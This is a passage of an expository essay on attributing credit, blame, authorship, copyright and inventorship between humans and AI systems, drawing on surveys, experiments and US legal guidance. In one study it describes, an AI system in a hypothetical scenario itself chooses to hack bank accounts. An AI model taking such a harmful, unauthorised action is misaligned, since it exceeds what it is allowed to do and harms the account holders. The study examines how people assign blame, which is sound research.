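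Another problem is that, unlike in a replay, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. Suppose the researcher spent an hour checking the data and found nothing, and the model suggested checking the memory settings. The model's suggestion looks better because nobody saw it fail, but it might have wasted two hours.

On the 127 control moments, knowing the outcome has the opposite effect on the judge. The judge can see that the researcher's step succeeded, so an untried alternative has to look better than a known success. Part of the difference between 64% and 20% may therefore come from what the judge knew about the researchers' steps rather than from the quality of the models' suggestions.

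Anthropic could get stronger evidence by running an experiment during real sessions. Whenever the researcher and Claude proposed different next steps, a coin toss would decide which to follow. If researchers solved 70 of 100 problems after following Claude's step and 60 of 100 after following their own, Claude's choices would have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. That difference would include the effects of everything the researcher and Claude did afterwards, which the judge can only predict.

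Even that experiment would measure how good a decision was, not who made it. The researchers made all 129 original choices, including the bad ones. The result would help a company decide whether to hand such choices to the AI, and doing so would reduce the researchers' share of the decisions.

### Describing contributions without a percentage

Mathematicians have a similar problem when an AI system helps to prove a theorem. If a mathematician suggests one crucial idea in a sentence and the AI then writes a thirty-page proof, counting words or steps would credit her with almost nothing. In 2026 the team behind Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from Google DeepMind, proposed rating the autonomy of AI-assisted results by level, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work. It also proposed publishing a human-AI interaction card with each result, showing the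 main exchanges that led to it.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how such a card could help. Agents based on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success as the share of a gap that the agents closed, between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A short card for the project might look like this:

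| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Humans |
| Writing the scoring rubric | Humans |
| Proposing hypotheses | Agents |
| Designing and running the experiments | Agents |

The humans' share would be close to 0 if we counted every decision, because the agents made so many small ones, and 50% if we counted the rows of the card. The card itself is more useful than either number because it shows that the agents found the method and humans decided what would count as success. A reader who doubts the result would then know to examine the rubric as well as the experiments.

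Somebody has to choose which exchanges a card includes, and a researcher who wants credit might leave out the message in which the AI suggested her best idea. Publishing the full transcript with the card would make the omission easier to detect. A card also can't show what the mathematician would have proved without the AI.

No one can average 400,000 cards either, so a company that wants to know whether its staff are handing over more decisions each month still needs to count something. It could use the same classifier and counting rule throughout, and have people write cards for a small random sample of sessions. If the count changed but the cards didn't, the agent would most likely have started making more small choices, without the staff having given up any important ones.

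## How do people and the law divide credit and blame?

Somebody has to judge how much credit or blame each participant in a project deserves, because a card that lists who proposed, approved and carried out each step doesn't show that. The obvious people to ask first are those who did the work.

### Do people know their own share?

Treuillier and Lalanne use "authorship calibration" to mean how well a writer's perceived authorship matches her actual authorship. For example, if a student wrote 40% of an essay according to a log but puts her share at 70%, she overestimates it by 30 percentage points. They examined calibration in the CoAuthor sessions, in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3. Writers who relied heavily on the AI tended to misjudge their authorship, while those who used it less were more accurate.

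Treuillier and Lalanne take this as a sign that AI can make it harder for people to see how much they contributed. It may, but the same pattern could appear if every writer said, without thinking about it, that 90% of her essay was her own work. A writer who did produce 90% would then look accurate, and one who produced 40% would be off by 50 points. Better evidence that heavy use makes people worse at judging their share would be that heavy users' answers hardly varied with their actual shares. A writer who used GPT-3 mainly to phrase her own argument could also reasonably claim more than the share calculated from the CoAuthor log.

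Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, measured both actual and perceived authorship. They gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. They judged actual authorship by how people used the AI's output, and perceived authorship by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they felt like the author of the text and how much they felt in control of the writing. Before each message to the AI, people also rated how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. This confidence generally fell as they worked. Those whose confidence held steady had higher authorship by both measures, and those who lost confidence were more likely to ask the AI to edit their text directly.

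Perceived and actual authorship therefore moved in the same direction across these groups, much as self-ratings followed measured shares in the factory-inspection experiments. The self-reports could still be poorly calibrated. If one group wrote 30% of its text and claimed 60%, and another wrote 60% and claimed 90%, the claims would rank the groups correctly but both would be 30 points too high. So self-reports may show which group contributed more without accurately showing how much anyone contributed. Asking for ratings can also change the thing being measured, since 19.2% of the participants said that the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more careful about their choices.

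What people claim about authorship may also differ from what they believe. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), participants wrote postcards to a friend with help. They didn't believe they had authored text that an AI wrote, but they were less likely to declare an AI's help than another person's.

### Less credit for the same contribution

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 IBM employees to see whether people credit an AI as they would credit a person. About half the participants, chosen at random, imagined writing a text at work with an AI system, and the rest imagined writing one with a colleague. They then decided how to credit this partner for various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is the sole author). At −2 the partner gets an acknowledgement, at −1 the partner is a secondary author,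 and at 0 the two are equal authors.

| What the partner did | Average score for an AI | Average score for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Wrote a few sentences | −1.74 | −1.38 |
| Elaborated on the participant's ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the participant's notes into a text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
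| Wrote the whole text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The survey covered 17 kinds of contribution in which the partner did something. The AI's average was lower than the colleague's for 15 of them, and the difference was statistically significant for 11.

We can convert these scores to shares on a scale from 0% (a score of −3) to 100% (a score of 3). A colleague who writes half the text then gets 47% of the authorship, while an AI that does the same gets 39%, so the participant's own share rises from 53% to 61% when the partner is an AI. These percentages are rough, because the step from an acknowledgement to secondary authorship may not be the same size as the step from secondary to equal authorship. The scenarios also addressed participants as "you", which may have led them to favour themselves, but both groups read the same wording, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

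The kind of contribution mattered as well as the amount. Across both groups, contributions of content, such as new ideas, averaged −1.03, and contributions of form, such as a better structure, averaged −1.94. One participant explained that only fixing the grammar is editing, while adding original thought makes somebody an author, but the scores don't follow that principle consistently. An AI that turned the participant's own notes into prose got nearly equal authorship, far more than one that added new ideas. People seem to give a lot of weight to whoever writes the sentences, even when the ideas are somebody else's.

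The AI also received more credit when it wrote the complete text without being asked (2.48) than when the participant asked it to (1.85). This fits the idea that a person contributes something by making a request, even if the two texts are the same.

People may give the AI less credit because they reward effort. In IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, the researchers suspect that people see mental work as more taxing for humans, and one participant said that credit "comes down to the effort that was put in by the human". If people are rewarding effort, the lower scores aren't a mistake, but they are a poor measure of influence.

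### IBM's attribution toolkit

The same group at IBM used the survey to design the AI Attribution Toolkit, a questionnaire that produces a short or long statement to attach to a piece of work. It has three main questions:

1. How much work did the human do relative to the AI?
2. What did the AI contribute?
3. Who reviewed and approved the final work?

The researchers had two models in mind: Creative Commons, a set of standard licences for sharing work online, and CRediT, a list of roles scientists use to state what each co-author did. Their own survey paper is labelled "AIA No AI 1.0", meaning that they wrote it without AI.

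The toolkit separates the amount of work, the kind of work and the approval, which improves on a single percentage or a box marked "AI used". It depends on honesty, though, and IBM Research reports that some IBM developers were reluctant to mark code they had written with an AI assistant because they would be embarrassed if their peers knew. Honest people may also struggle to judge how much of the work was theirs. If heavy users are the worst judges of their own share, the statements will be least accurate where AI did the most work.

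The third question is who is accountable, which a record of contributions can't settle. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure and provenance can show that an AI was involved, but not who understands a judgement, endorses it and answers for it. One of its examples is peer review, where a person can be responsible for a judgement that isn't really hers.

The reverse mistake is to treat approval as a contribution. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI in mathematical research, considers a proof in which an AI supplied a key lemma, a smaller result on which the main theorem depends. When the mathematicians check the lemma and find it correct, readers have more reason to trust the theorem, but the lemma is still an AI-assisted contribution. The paper recommends describing the main components of a proof and the AI's role in each, because labels such as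 "human-proved" and "AI-proved" hide where the important ideas came from.

### More blame for the person with an AI partner

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that when a person and an AI do bad work together, people often blame the person rather than the AI. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member team that had made a mistake while processing bank loans. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants rated the person's responsibility from 0 to 100, imagining themselves as that person in some versions and judging somebody else in others.

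| Study | Whom participants judged | Mistake | Partner was a person | Partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | Somebody else | Falsification and irresponsible lending | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2 | Somebody else | Filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | Themselves | Irresponsible lending | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | Somebody else | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 |
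| 4 | Themselves | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 |

In every comparison, the person got 7 to 14 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI. People judging themselves also accepted more responsibility, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act than a person, so the human seemed to be the one who could have decided otherwise. The researchers also tested whether the AI threatened participants' sense of their own worth and whether participants thought it had no mind, but neither explained the effect. They didn't register their plans before collecting the data, which leaves more room for chance findings, but six results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. A bigger limitation is that participants were imagining a loan office. A real loan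 officer whose job is at risk may be less willing to take the blame.

### When the AI chooses the method

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* seems to point the other way. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied how much the human and the AI had each decided before the AI hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the human and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses.

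| Who decided what | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human chose the goal (making money) and the method (hacking) | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The human chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. Whenever the AI chose the method, participants blamed it more than the human.

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who had an AI partner with a person who had a human one, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared the human with the AI in the same story. A person can get less blame than her AI partner and still get more than she would have with a human partner. Carro and Lagnado also told participants exactly who had chosen to hack the accounts, while the loan stories didn't identify the culprit. People apparently blame whoever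 made the harmful choice if they know who it was, and otherwise blame the party they think was free to choose.

Some of the causal ratings are hard to reconcile with any measure of influence. The human in the bottom row was only using the system and chose neither the goal nor the method, yet scored 48, almost as much as the human who had asked it to make money. In the top row, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. Their idea of a cause therefore includes more than the but-for test, probably including who was in charge.

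How people assign responsibility also depends on the outcome. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy in which 940 people judged a driver who had help from an AI assistant or from an instrument without AI. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were only tools but still held them partly responsible for what happened, unlike the instrument without AI. They gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when there was a crash. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate.

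### Can ratings serve as a measure?

Such ratings are a poor basis for decision shares, because they were never portions of a whole and they depend on who else appears in the story. In the top row of the hacking study, the human's 82.0 and the AI's 62.2 add up to 144.2, and dividing by that total would give the human 57%. The same calculation gives 39% in the middle row and 38% in the bottom one. But when Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings of the human user, but not those of the AI. The user's share would therefore fall just because the story mentioned a company that must have existed all along.

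Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the fourth loan study, people with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 55.6, and outsiders rated the responsibility of somebody with a human partner at 55.1. These figures are close because the effect of having an AI partner cancelled out the effect of judging oneself. If two companies reported them, they would wrongly appear to describe the same situation.

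Suppose the contract with Birch goes badly and the company asks its staff to rate how responsible the manager was. Their average rating might be ten points higher because she worked with an agent rather than her deputy, even if she did the same things. The company could estimate this bias by giving everyone the same log, telling a random half of them that her partner was a colleague, and comparing the two groups' average ratings.

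Ratings are more useful for predicting how people will react. If the company wants to know whether staff will accept a division of bonuses as fair, it should ask them. Ratings also matter to lawyers because, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. A jury's intuitions may affect who pays for an accident, whatever a causal model shows.

### Copyright and control over expression

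Copyright in work made by a human and an AI depends on who controlled the expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that existing law can handle AI without new legislation. Copyright doesn't cover material that an AI generated entirely, or material where a human had too little control over the expression. An author can use AI as an aid without losing her copyright. According to the Office's announcement, AI output is protected only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

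The US Copyright Office considers a question close to how much of a result the person determined, but it doesn't answer with a number. It decides case by case whether the human contribution is sufficient, and it protects only the parts that a human created. For example, its 2023 registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney, covered the text, which a person had written, and the way she had selected and arranged the text and pictures. It didn't cover the pictures themselves.

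Knowing what percentage of a text a person wrote is of little use to a court deciding a copyright claim. Suppose the manager rewrote 100 of the 1,000 words in her supplier report, and a competitor copies one paragraph. If the agent wrote that paragraph and she left it alone, she has no copyright in its wording. If she rewrote it creatively, she may have a claim.

The report also says that prompts alone don't give a person enough control with current, generally available technology. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the office's example, an AI picture of a cat in a robe. The picture followed the prompt, but the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, or the out-of-place human hand, so the AI filled these in.

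This argument isn't conclusive. Copyright has long covered photographs, even though a photographer doesn't choose the shape of every cloud either. The office's position also depends on how well AI systems follow instructions, and the office has promised to reconsider it if the technology changes.

The copyright test can reverse a ranking based on influence. In Kim and colleagues' example, one student dictated every goal and constraint over a hundred turns, while the other typed every word of an essay whose thesis the AI proposed. The first student influenced her essay more, but she would have no copyright in the text if she supplied only prompts and none of her own wording survives. The second student would own the copyright in her wording, because copyright protects expression and not ideas.

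### The court cases

In the best-known American case, Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own, and he wanted the machine named as the author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, holding that a work's author must be human in the first instance. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Because Thaler claimed no human author, the courts didn't have to decide how much human involvement would be enough.

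Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize in Colorado. He refined it through more than 600 prompts, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, and then altered the result with Photoshop and other software. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture and defended the refusal in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Its January 2026 *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* argues that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite output, and that neither makes him the author of the image, however much effort he put in.

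He would get more credit under an information measure. If he chose one of four images after each of 600 prompts, his choices alone would supply up to 1,200 bits. The office gives him no credit for choosing a finished image, although it protects the creative arrangement of several AI images, as in the comic book.

Allen could probably have registered his own changes. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and says it would have registered the parts he created if he had disclaimed the rest. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier. But its brief is one side's argument, and the case was still pending in late May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) said it might offer guidance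 on what a human user can own.

Other countries set the threshold differently. According to He and colleagues, writing in early 2025, British law protects "computer-generated works" and gives the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary for their creation. Allen would have a much stronger claim under that rule, because he wrote the prompts and ran the software, and the rule doesn't require control over the expression. In China, two court decisions have indicated that a user or a platform's developer can hold copyright in AI-generated content if it is an "original intellectual achievement". None of these rules involves calculating a share.

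### Patents and conception

Under US patent law, inventorship depends on conception. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) takes its definition of conception from earlier court decisions, which require an inventor to form in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. She must know every claimed feature clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research.

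Suppose an engineer wants to patent a packaging film that dissolves in seawater. Her patent would claim a polymer, an additive and a thickness. She works out the polymer and the thickness, and an AI system suggests the additive. Counting features would credit her with two thirds of the invention. Under the conception test, she hasn't conceived the film at all until she has the additive. Once she understands how all three features work together, she may have conceived all of it, because the guidance allows inventors to use ideas from other sources and compares AI systems to laboratory equipment.

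The guidance is less clear about a case where the AI proposes the entire film and she only recognises that it will work. It says that an AI may generate ideas and remain a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", but it doesn't say whether understanding a finished answer counts as conceiving it. Its rule for new plant varieties suggests that recognition may not be enough, since the inventor of a plant must have both helped to create it and noticed that it was unique.

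The patent office's previous guidance, from February 2024, came closer to measuring a contribution. It applied the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. One factor is whether a person's contribution is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention. The office has now withdrawn that approach for a person working alone with AI. An AI system isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor, so in the office's view there is no one to compare that person with. If the engineer and a colleague both worked on the film, the factors would still apply to the two of them, whether or not they used AI.

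The patent office also generally presumes that an application names the right inventors. Unless someone has reason to question it, the office accepts the engineer's own statement that she invented the film. If she relied heavily on the AI, she may misjudge whether that is true.
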